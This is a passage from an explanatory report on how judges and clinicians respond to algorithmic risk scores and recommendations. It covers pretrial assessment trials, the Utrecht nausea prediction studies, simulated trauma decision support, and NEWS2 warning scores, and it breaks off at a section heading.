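| Designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Designed for those applicants, and silent on uncertain types | 80.1% |

The most successful algorithm ignored engineers, because participants already knew to hire them. People overrode it in 26 per cent of decisions, compared with 20 per cent for the algorithm designed to be followed every time, but they made better decisions with it. Withholding some recommendations also led to better decisions than the algorithm designed to be followed every time, but it did not improve decisions further once the recommendations focused on sales and communications.

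The experiment shows that the best advice for a person differs from the best decision for a machine acting alone, but not why people follow advice. The recommendations contained real information about personality, and the newer model describes whether people comply but assumes no motive.

### Less trouble to follow

Kentucky judges had to state a reason only when they overrode the recommendation, so following it took less effort. This requirement began on the same day as the recommendation, so Albright's estimates include its effect. But the reason could be very short, and judges still overrode the recommendation more often than not, so effort seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in releases. Having to give a reason may also make judges expect to have to defend the decision later, in which case the requirement influences them through fear of blame as well as effort.

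In one version of their model, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) add a fixed penalty, *d*, for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not it is a mistake. With *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, the judge's risk threshold for detention is 30 per cent after a recommendation to release and 10 per cent after a recommendation to detain. Loss aversion produces much the same shifts, so it would be hard to tell the two explanations apart from ordinary cases.

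Cases in which the judge is certain would distinguish the two explanations. A judge who dreads only mistakes has no reason to follow a recommendation that is certainly wrong, but a judge who faces a fixed cost for rejecting it might follow it anyway if that cost is large enough. With *F* = 1, a judge facing a fixed cost above 1 would follow a recommendation to detain even a person who was certain to behave well.

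### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could give judges realistic cases, each with an exact probability of misconduct, and randomly decide which judges also see recommendations. The experimenter could then change the conditions for some judges to remove one possible cause of the recommendations' effect at a time. The table shows what should happen to the effect if only one cause were responsible.

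| Change to the experiment | Information | Blame | Mistakes that feel worse | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges learn exactly how the designers set the cutoff and what they wanted | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Judges know that nobody reviewing their decisions will see the recommendation | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Judges must give a short reason for every decision, whether or not it follows the recommendation | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

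If the effect remained after all three changes, it could come from mistakes feeling worse or from respect for whoever issued the recommendation. The experimenter could tell some judges that the recommendation came from the legislature and others that it came from a software company. If respect for the law contributes to the effect, the effect should be larger in the first group.

Judges in every condition of the experiment would also need to see recommendations in the same share of their cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge's responsiveness might depend on an experiment's design. In one version of the model, judges follow recommendations more often when they see them in more of their cases. If that share differed between two groups, a difference in how often they followed recommendations could reflect how familiar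 the judges were with the tool rather than why they followed it.

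## Why do judges often depart from risk assessments?

Judges depart from risk assessments mainly because they disagree about how cautious to be and care about things that the assessment leaves out or weighs differently. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge went against the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases. Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city also override recommendations often, and when they do, most of them predict misconduct less accurately than the algorithm. The recommendations still changed some decisions in both places.

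### The Public Safety Assessment and its matrix

The Wisconsin trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures developed in 2013. The scoring, which is the same everywhere, uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a raised risk of arrest for violence.

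A local matrix converts the scores into a recommendation. The City of New Orleans combines the two scores into a risk level from 1 to 5, according to its *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*. Anyone with the lowest score for missing court starts in Level 1, anyone with the highest is in Level 5, and the violence flag raises the level by one. Another city could set different cutoffs for the same scores.

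The first version of this matrix, the Decision Making Framework, matched scores and charges to a recommended decision, which could include detention or money bail. In 2018 its makers replaced it with a Release Conditions Matrix, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*. The new matrix should not recommend detention or money bail, or automatically raise the level for a serious charge. It should also avoid orange and red, which can needlessly worry decision makers.

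The new name reflects a change in when the matrix applies. The old matrix helped a judge decide whether to release someone, while the new one applies only after the judge has decided to release them. A judge who detains a defendant is therefore not departing from the new matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* also states that the PSA on its own does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone. But the *PSA Scoring App*, the software that calculates the scores, includes the local matrix, so a judge may well receive the scores and the recommendation together.

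### The trial in Dane County

Dane County adopted the PSA in 2017 with the old framework. At a first hearing, which usually lasted three to seven minutes, a judicial officer called a commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which the commissioner and both lawyers received a printout with the scores and the recommendation if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd. This procedure continued from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

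The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole printout and can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores. It also tested a framework that its makers abandoned partway through the trial. As late as 2021, *Best Practices in Pretrial* (Alsdorf and Ireland) was advising Dane County to replace that framework.

In the 2,262 cases from the first year, the commissioner granted signature bonds to 68.9 per cent of defendants with a printout and 71.1 per cent of those without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the printout made decisions more lenient for some low scores and harsher for high ones, and these changes partly cancelled out. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results and gives the example of defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new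 arrest.

| Decision for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 | With printout | Without printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

The first-year data also suggested that the printout made bail amounts more uniform, cutting their variance by about half. That finding is fragile because the amounts ran up to $1 million, and two bails of that size in one group would be enough to produce the whole difference.

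Danser and colleagues found no significant change in missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. They tentatively suggest two reasons. First, the scores did not separate defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail seemed to deter few people. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave under a more lenient bail decision but not under a stricter one. If so, even perfect predictions could not have improved outcomes much by changing who had to pay bail.

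### How much of the agreement was deference?

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the same trial, using interim data that covered about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of the cases analysed. In those cases, the recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge's decision.

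The printout raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points. If the judge would have disagreed in a third of cases without seeing it, the printout reduced the number of disagreements by about one in six, so most of them remained.

It is hard to tell whether the printout improved the judge's decisions, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem. If 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees a printout for only one group, the number of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both. If 620 of these people receive signature bonds without the printout and only 600 do with it, the judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily from about 20 more people in the printout group, even though nobody can identify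 them. Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

If the matrix had made every decision, it would have demanded cash unnecessarily from more people than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly better for anyone who thinks an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Someone with that view would demand cash only when the risk of a new arrest was at least about 64 per cent, which is a very high threshold. For someone who would demand cash at lower risks, the data don't settle whether the judge or the matrix did better. The matrix was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 1:100 to 100:1.

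### What the commissioner used and what he ignored

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the trial's cases. He told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the score for missing court and the past absences behind it, then at whether the defendant already had a pending case, then at the score for new arrests. He gave little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and gave the matrix less attention than the scores. He doubted that the matrix was based on evidence and suspected that it came from a hurried debate about community standards. He also questioned the definition of violence, which by his account covered a shove but not firing a gun into a building.

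Nicholas McNamara, a county judge, described much the same habit. When he reviewed bail later in a case, he used the two scores and the records behind them but paid little attention to the flag or the recommendation. Few of his colleagues looked at the printouts at that stage.

Part of the commissioner's resistance had a legal basis. Wisconsin law limited bail to the amount necessary to make the defendant return to court, but the matrix also included the risks of new crimes and violence. A commissioner who set bail to secure the defendant's return therefore had good reason to prefer the score for missing court to a recommendation that combined all three risks.

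His account doesn't fully match his decisions. When he had a printout, he granted signature bonds to 15 per cent fewer of the defendants with a violence flag. He may have been reacting to the long criminal records that tend to come with a flag, which the printout set out more clearly than the lawyers did. Or the flag may have influenced him more than he realised. The interview isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the mismatch shows the danger of relying on judges' own accounts of how they use a tool.

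The judge called the tool "the best tool I have" and said he would be astonished if it had no effect on outcomes. He often asked the lawyers to explain why their requests differed from the printout. So a judge can like a tool, use it daily and still reject its recommendation in a large share of cases.

### Did the trial change how the judge behaved?

The trial may have altered the behaviour it was measuring, because the same judge alternated between cases with and without a printout. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might disregard a score that is available only half the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* argues that this alternation casts doubt on the usual assumption that seeing a printout in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next.

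If a judge follows the tool only after seeing it in more than 60 per cent of cases, a trial that shows it in half of them will find no effect, even though the judge would follow it every time under full adoption. A trial could also overstate the tool's eventual influence. In one of the paper's models, the judge becomes less responsive after seeing many high-risk predictions, and in another after seeing many wrong ones. The judge would see more of both under full adoption.

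These are models of what might happen, not findings about Dane County. But the commissioner reported that, as he grew used to the tool, he thought he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. If his guesses influenced his decisions, they made the two halves of the trial more alike, and the measured effect is smaller than the true one.

A better design would include more than one judge and give each the tool in a different share of their cases. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Comparing the commissioner's decisions before and after this change would be a rough test, though the Covid-19 pandemic soon disrupted the courts.

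### When judges override, are they right?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places to adopt a pretrial risk assessment. The judges responded to the tool's recommendation, since release rates fell sharply at the score where it changed from release to detain. But they also frequently overrode it, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones.

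Angelova and colleagues evaluated the overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's overrides worsened the choice of whom to release. Because the release rate is held fixed, a judge isn't rated worse simply for being more lenient or more cautious than the algorithm's designers.

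Some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The study estimated this from defendants released by more lenient judges, who had received similar cases more or less at random. The results depend on that extrapolation, though they held up under several methods.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The skilled 10 per cent overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, so a court could not identify them by their override rates. They also overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper to those the other judges chose.

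The skilled judges differed from the less skilled in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

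This finding and the Dane County result, where the judge demanded unnecessary cash bail less often than the matrix would have, can both be true because the studies measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the matrix's existing cutoffs, which were harsher than the judge, so some of the extra unnecessary bail comes from those cutoffs. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference and tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better. A judge can rank people less accurately than an algorithm and still be right to reject a recommendation whose cutoff is too strict.

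### Leniency for the young in Virginia

Judges may also override risk assessments because they have aims other than predicting crime. Virginia began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative received one.

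Young defendants benefited most from judges' discretion. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people seem less blameworthy. After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. These overrides were not prediction errors if the judges knew the risk and chose leniency anyway.

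That defence doesn't apply to every departure. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more lenient with white defendants with high scores than with black defendants with the same scores, and the racial gap in sentences grew. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time.

Angelova and colleagues argue against the mercy explanation, at least for bail. The law in the city they studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and their results were similar within separate age groups. Leniency toward young defendants out of sympathy would therefore have served an aim the law did not allow, though Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges pursue such aims anyway.

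### Why frequent overrides don't rule out influence

An override rate depends heavily on where the designers set the cutoff. Kentucky's recommendations were much more lenient than its judges, and Dane County's were harsher than its commissioner. Both led to many overrides, although both also moved decisions in the recommended direction. If Dane County had recommended signature bonds for more people, the commissioner's override rate could have fallen even if his decisions had stayed the same.

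Local incentives also affect whether judges follow risk assessments. Stevenson and Doleac expect recommendations to do little to carry out a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from them. Virginia's judges still made the final decision. Many of those interviewed also worried about the consequences of releasing someone who reoffends. A low score offers protection from blame, which could explain why sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia adopted a tool meant only to lengthen them.

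The Dane County data can't show how much such incentives matter, because one commissioner made nearly all the decisions. More cases would make the estimate for that commissioner more precise, but they wouldn't show how a judge who had a different temperament or faced an election would respond to the same printout.

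## Do clinicians act on a risk estimate, or only on a recommended treatment?

Clinicians change treatment when they see only a risk estimate, but in a large Dutch trial the change did not measurably help patients. A later study in the same hospital added a recommended treatment, and patients did better. Because the two studies had different designs, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the recommendation.

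### Assistive and directive support

Medical researchers call a prediction tool assistive if it gives only the risk, and directive if it also suggests a test or treatment. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* credits the distinction to Reilly and Evans. In *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006), they warned that very few prediction tools had been formally tested for their effect on patient care.

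An assistive tool displays a risk score or category, while a directive tool displays a recommendation, with or without the score. The case for assistive tools depends on accurate predictions leading to better decisions. For that to happen, the doctor has to decide what level of risk calls for action, know which treatments work, and remember to combine the two while busy with other things.

### Showing anaesthetists the risk of nausea

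Anaesthetists at the University Medical Center Utrecht tested that assumption on nausea and vomiting after surgery, which are common and unpleasant but rarely dangerous. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, describe the model they used. It adds up seven facts about the patient and the operation:

log(odds of nausea) = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 if female − 0.50 if a smoker + 0.60 for past motion sickness or nausea after surgery + 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery + 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic − 1.16 if going home the same day.

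A 40-year-old woman has abdominal surgery with an inhaled anaesthetic and stays in hospital afterwards. She doesn't smoke and gets motion sick. Her total is 1.23, which means a risk of 77 per cent. A man of the same age who smokes and has no history of motion sickness has a risk of 13 per cent if he has a minor operation with the same anaesthetic and goes home that day.

In 2006 and 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients, either to see each patient's risk on screen throughout the operation or to work as usual. The anaesthetists who saw the risk also attended sessions on the model and on how well the preventive drugs work. Nobody told them how many drugs to give at a particular risk.

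The table shows three of the ten risk groups. The averages come from the published percentages of patients who received each number of preventive treatments, including none.

| Predicted risk | Treatments per patient, risk not shown | Treatments per patient, risk shown | Nausea or vomiting, risk not shown | Nausea or vomiting, risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
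| 42–47% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 44% | 44% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |

Anaesthetists who saw the risk estimate gave more treatment to high-risk patients and slightly less to low-risk ones, as the researchers wanted. But 41 per cent of their patients had nausea or vomiting within a day, against 43 per cent of patients whose anaesthetists did not see it. The odds ratio was 0.97 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10), so the data are compatible with no effect on nausea or vomiting.

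One reason is that prescribing changed less than the researchers had expected. They had planned for nausea to fall by about a third, assuming that high-risk patients would get more than one extra drug. But patients in the top tenth of risk got an average of half a treatment more, and patients as a whole got about a tenth of a treatment more.

That doesn't explain everything. If each drug cuts the risk by a quarter, as the researchers assumed, an average of half a drug more per patient should have lowered the rate in the top tenth from 69 per cent to about 60, but it was 68. Results for single groups are noisy, though: in the next tenth down, the rate was 58 per cent with the risk shown and 64 without. The drugs may also have worked less well on ordinary surgical patients than in earlier trials, many of which had selected people at high risk.

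### Why the number was hard to use

Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2016), in *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, interviewed eight of the trial's anaesthetists and surveyed 53 of the 57 whose patients were included in its analysis. Most made decisions about nausea by intuition. Those who had seen the risk estimates said they used them but couldn't explain how. One had relied on the estimates for a while, then gradually stopped without knowing why.

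Other problems had little to do with the form of the output. Many of the anaesthetists considered nausea less important than other complications. The model also did not account for the harms of treatment, such as the danger of giving dexamethasone, a steroid, to a patient with diabetes. After the first year, the researchers sent each anaesthetist who saw the risks a report on how many of their own patients had been sick. One senior doctor had been giving more preventive drugs and complained that "it did not change a thing".

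The anaesthetists also had different thresholds for treatment. When those assigned to see the risk joined the trial, the median risk at which they said they would start preventive treatment was 30 per cent, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 20 to 50 per cent. Two doctors who saw the same risk of 40 per cent could therefore treat the patient differently, whereas a recommendation would have offered them a common threshold.

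Anaesthetists who had worked with the risk estimate alone wanted a recommendation more than those who hadn't, and those interviewed expected to follow it usually. Anaesthetists in the other group thought the estimate would serve mainly as a reminder and a recommendation would add little. Kappen and colleagues conclude that presenting only a number hindered doctors, because turning it into a treatment took effort they could not easily spare. The interviews make that plausible, but they took place at the end of the trial, and the eight people interviewed may not accurately remember why they gave or withheld a drug.

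### Adding the recommendation

The Utrecht researchers then put the model back on screen and added a recommended treatment, based largely on international guidelines, beside the risk. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares 1,483 surgical inpatients from before and after the change. Afterwards, anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs each. The odds ratio for nausea and vomiting was 0.60 (confidence interval 0.43 to 0.83). For a patient who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of being sick, that means a chance of about 38 per cent. The reduction was larger in high-risk patients (odds ratio 0.45).

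Chance would not easily explain the gap between 0.97 in the trial and 0.60 in the later study. The ratio of the later figure to the trial's is about 0.62, with an approximate confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.88. But differences between the studies might explain the gap.

The later study compared a risk plus a recommendation with usual care, and had no group that saw the risk alone. Estimating the effect of adding the recommendation therefore means comparing the study's result with that of a trial done years earlier. The later study was not randomised, and other changes in the hospital between the two periods could have affected the result. Kappen and colleagues point out that 34 of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the later study had taken part in the trial and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. The later study also included only people who stayed in hospital,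 while about a third of those in the trial went home the same day.

The recommendation also gave the doctors information that the risk estimate alone did not. "Give two drugs" includes a judgement about how much treatment a risk of 60 per cent calls for. If the anaesthetists had been unsure about that, they may have followed the advice because it told them how much to give, and a printed table of risks and doses might have worked as well.

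Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation probably caused the improvement, because both prescribing and nausea changed most in the patients at highest risk. That pattern is evidence against a general drift in the hospital as the cause. It is weaker evidence against the influence of the trial's results, because anaesthetists who had learned from the trial that they were under-treating high-risk patients would have produced the same pattern.

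### Recommendations elsewhere

Other hospitals have had less success with directive support for the same problem. Gruss, Kappen and colleagues (2023), in *Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, followed 57,401 patients at one centre from 2015 to 2017. Clinicians first received emails about which of their patients had been sick, and later daily emails recommending preventive drugs for the next patients. Compliance with the recommendations improved by 5.5 per cent. Patients needed fewer drugs for nausea in the recovery room, but the share who had nausea there did not fall significantly.

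Compliance may have risen so little because an email sent before the operation is easier to forget than a message on the screen during it. Gruss and colleagues also counted nausea only in the recovery room, whereas the Utrecht trial followed patients for 24 hours. The study is still a reason not to assume that every recommendation will work.

Timely reminders seem to do better. *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care* summarises two Dutch studies by Kooij in which a computer reminded staff to give preventive drugs. In the first (2010), reminders appeared when staff were about to deviate from the department's guideline, and adherence was 79 per cent with reminders and 39 per cent without. In the second (2012), reminders began at the clinic visit before surgery, and 23 per cent of patients were sick, compared with 27 per cent without reminders. Neither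 study was randomised or compared reminders with a risk estimate alone.

A study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center aimed to find out how best to present automated recommendations on nausea, according to the trial-listing website Syfrah (2015). It had no randomised comparison, because all 27,034 participants were in a single group whose anaesthetists received recommendations on screen and by email.

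Vanderbilt is now recruiting for a larger trial, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Advancing Strategies to Optimize the PerIopeRativE Management of PostOperative Nausea and Vomiting*. It is a repeated crossover trial, which alternates periods under different conditions, and its target is 19,480 participants, according to PlainTrial. It should give better evidence on whether alerts change treatment and reduce nausea, which is a different question from whether a recommendation works better than a risk estimate.

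### What reviews can add

The belief that recommendations work better is older than the Utrecht studies. Kawamoto and colleagues (2005) compared the features of many decision support systems and linked recommendations to success. Such a comparison can mislead, because systems that make recommendations may also deal with simpler problems or fit better into a doctor's routine. Kappen and colleagues similarly criticize reviews that combine very different clinical problems and settings. In 2018, the Utrecht group found hardly any direct evidence that directive tools have more effect.

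*Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 randomised trials and classified each rule as assistive or directive. Most of the rules were directive, and the trials compared having a rule with not having one, so they offer little basis for comparing the two forms.

The directive rules had mixed results. In five trials on sore throats, they reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14 per cent. In three trials on children with fever and a possible serious infection, they did not improve care. Antibiotic prescribing also fell in three trials on suspected pneumonia, but in two of these the doctors had to follow the rule, so those two trials do not show whether doctors would have chosen to follow it.

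Even when clinicians follow a recommendation, patients' outcomes may not improve. In *The effect of providing prescribing recommendations on appropriate prescribing* (Boersma, Huibers and colleagues, 2019), a randomised trial among older patients awaiting surgery, recommendations improved the choice of drugs but did not affect deaths after the operation.

### Trauma decisions against the clock

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared information with recommendations more directly, and under time pressure. The researchers asked 35 clinicians to judge 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. Participants heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds for each case and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide. The analysis covers two decisions per case, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. It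 includes 816 decisions from 34 participants, because one clinician had technical problems.

In three cases, participants had no AI. In another three, a simulated AI display organised the facts as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

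| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The difference between recommendations and information, in the last row, was not, so it remains unclear whether recommendations help more than information does. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk estimate, since participants never saw one without the other. The information display contained no risk prediction, so it was not an assistive tool like the Utrecht one.

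The timing of the answers gives a further reason for doubt. Most people settled on an answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendation had appeared. In cases where a recommendation was due to follow, these early answers were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent with information alone and 56 per cent with no AI. Until the recommendation appeared, that display worked in the same way as information alone, so the recommendation can't have made the early answers more accurate. Part of the gap arises because at least 16 people corrected wrong answers after the recommendation appeared, which removed those answers from the early group. That is probably too few to explain the whole gap, and chance or a different mix of cases may account for the rest.

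The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. In interviews while Mastrianni and colleagues were designing the display, one doctor objected to a bare risk level for much the same reason as the Utrecht anaesthetists. This doctor would respond to "medium risk" by wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others worried about the legal consequences of rejecting advice that the hospital had on record.

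### The benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice

Advice can improve decisions on average and still mislead some people when it is wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues recorded what participants did when a recommendation contradicted an answer they had already given, so the improvement and the harm can be examined separately.

| Participant's answer | Recommendation | Kept the answer | Switched |
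|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 51 | 15 |
| Correct | Wrong | 29 | 2 |

The experts corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers (23 per cent) after correct advice, and changed 2 of 31 correct answers to wrong ones (6 per cent) after wrong advice. Relative AI reliance was therefore low and relative self-reliance was high. The experts deferred little, which protected them from bad recommendations but left most of their mistakes in place.

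Suppose that 45 of every 100 unaided answers are wrong, and that the advice is right three-quarters of the time, whether or not the clinician's own answer is right. At those rates, correct advice would fix about eight answers in 100 and wrong advice would spoil about one. The estimate for spoiled answers is very uncertain because it depends on two people's decisions.

Wrong advice might also do more harm if it came earlier. Twelve participants had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, and six of them then gave the answer it recommended. Some of the six would have made the mistake anyway, but people who have not committed to an answer have less reason to resist the advice. In the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, clinicians saw the advice before they made any decision, and biased recommendations influenced them. A hospital that shows recommendations sooner, so that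 fewer clinicians miss them, may therefore increase both the benefit of good recommendations and the harm of wrong ones.

The Utrecht studies reveal much less about harm. Their main outcome was nausea, which counted patients who needed a drug and didn't get one, but not patients who took a drug unnecessarily. Treating everyone would have looked good on that measure. The trial did not actively look for side effects, and the later study's abstract reports only prescribing and nausea. It concludes that a hospital wanting to eliminate nausea must use the drugs more liberally and set lower thresholds for recommending them. The fall in nausea cannot show whether that is worthwhile, because the answer also depends on how bad an unnecessary dose is compared with a day of vomiting.

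## What do colour-coded warning scores change on hospital wards?

Colour seems to help people find abnormal readings on a patient's chart faster, but it is unclear whether colour itself helps patients. Hospitals introduce it together with instructions on whom to call and how quickly, so studies on wards measure their combined effect.

### From vital signs to a response

The UK's standard early warning score, NEWS2, comes from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Nurses score each of six routine measurements from 0 to 3, depending on how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Here is the score for an invented woman with a chest infection.

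| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

On the chart, the colour behind a reading gets warmer as its points increase, with red for a reading worth 3 points. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) assigns a response to each level.

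| Score | Minimum frequency of checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Continue routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| One red reading | Every hour | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | Every hour | A clinician trained in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers moving the patient to a higher-dependency or intensive care unit |

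With 6 points, the woman needs an urgent assessment. If she later needs oxygen to keep her saturation at 95 per cent, her total rises to 8 and she needs the critical care team.

NEWS2 therefore combines a score, a category and a recommendation. The recommendation covers who should see the patient and how soon, but not what treatment to give. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *So you've calculated the NEWS2 score*, clinicians have asked for clarification on what to do once they have the total.

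A red reading triggers a review, but a patient with no red readings can also be in great danger. Someone who scores 2 points on every measurement except consciousness, and 2 more for receiving oxygen, has a total of 12 without a red reading. A nurse who looked only for red would miss that patient, so the nurse still has to add up the points.

Staff can override NEWS2 on their own authority only to escalate care. The Royal College of Physicians says nurses should escalate whenever they are worried, whatever the score, but should refer the decision to someone more senior if they think the score exaggerates the danger. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for any departure from the recommendation, whereas ward staff need to record one only for doing less than the score prescribes. This implies that missing a deteriorating patient is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

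### The score in sepsis guidance

NEWS2, which dates from December 2017, is still the latest version, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score*, although a review was due in 2023. NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* uses it to grade the risk of severe illness or death from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score of 7 or more suggests high risk, 5 or 6 moderate risk, 1 to 4 low risk, and 0 very low risk.

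High-risk patients who have not yet had antibiotics for the episode should get them within an hour of staff calculating the score. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians, gives a limit of three hours for moderate risk and six for low risk, to allow time for tests. When the invented woman goes from 6 points to 8, the limit falls from three hours to one. The category leads to a recommended treatment as well as a visit, though NICE tells clinicians to use their judgement and consider other diagnoses. NICE's guideline update, scheduled for September 2026, concerns the procalcitonin blood test, not the NEWS2 bands.

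The Royal College of Physicians reports what happened to 2,003 patients with sepsis, grouped by their first score in the emergency department.

| First score | Died within 30 days | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5.5% | 8% |
| 5–6 | 11.3% | 23% |
| 7–8 | 13.3% | 27% |
| 9–20 | 27.6% | 35% |

Patients with 7 or 8 points did only slightly worse than those with 5 or 6, although the prescribed response becomes much stronger at 7. The death rate doubles within the top band. Faster treatment of the sickest patients may have narrowed some of these gaps. But the designers chose the cutoffs by considering both risk and how often each cutoff would trigger an alert.

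### Giving oxygen to improve the score

A warning score can also affect treatment in ways its designers did not intend. Some people, most often those with chronic lung disease, retain carbon dioxide and should have an oxygen saturation of only 88 to 92 per cent. Too much oxygen can make them dangerously ill. Under the original 2012 score, such a patient with a saturation of 90 per cent while on oxygen had 5 points from saturation and oxygen use alone. Turning up the oxygen until the saturation reached 97 per cent reduced this to 2 points, even though it put the patient in more danger.

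Users raised this concern, and NEWS2 added a separate oxygen scale for these patients. On the new scale, the same patient gets 2 points at 90 per cent and 5 at 97. The Royal College of Physicians doesn't estimate how often staff had given too much oxygen because of the score. Still, the case shows why a hospital should check what staff do to lower a patient's score, as well as whether they respond when it rises.

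### Does colour help people spot deterioration?

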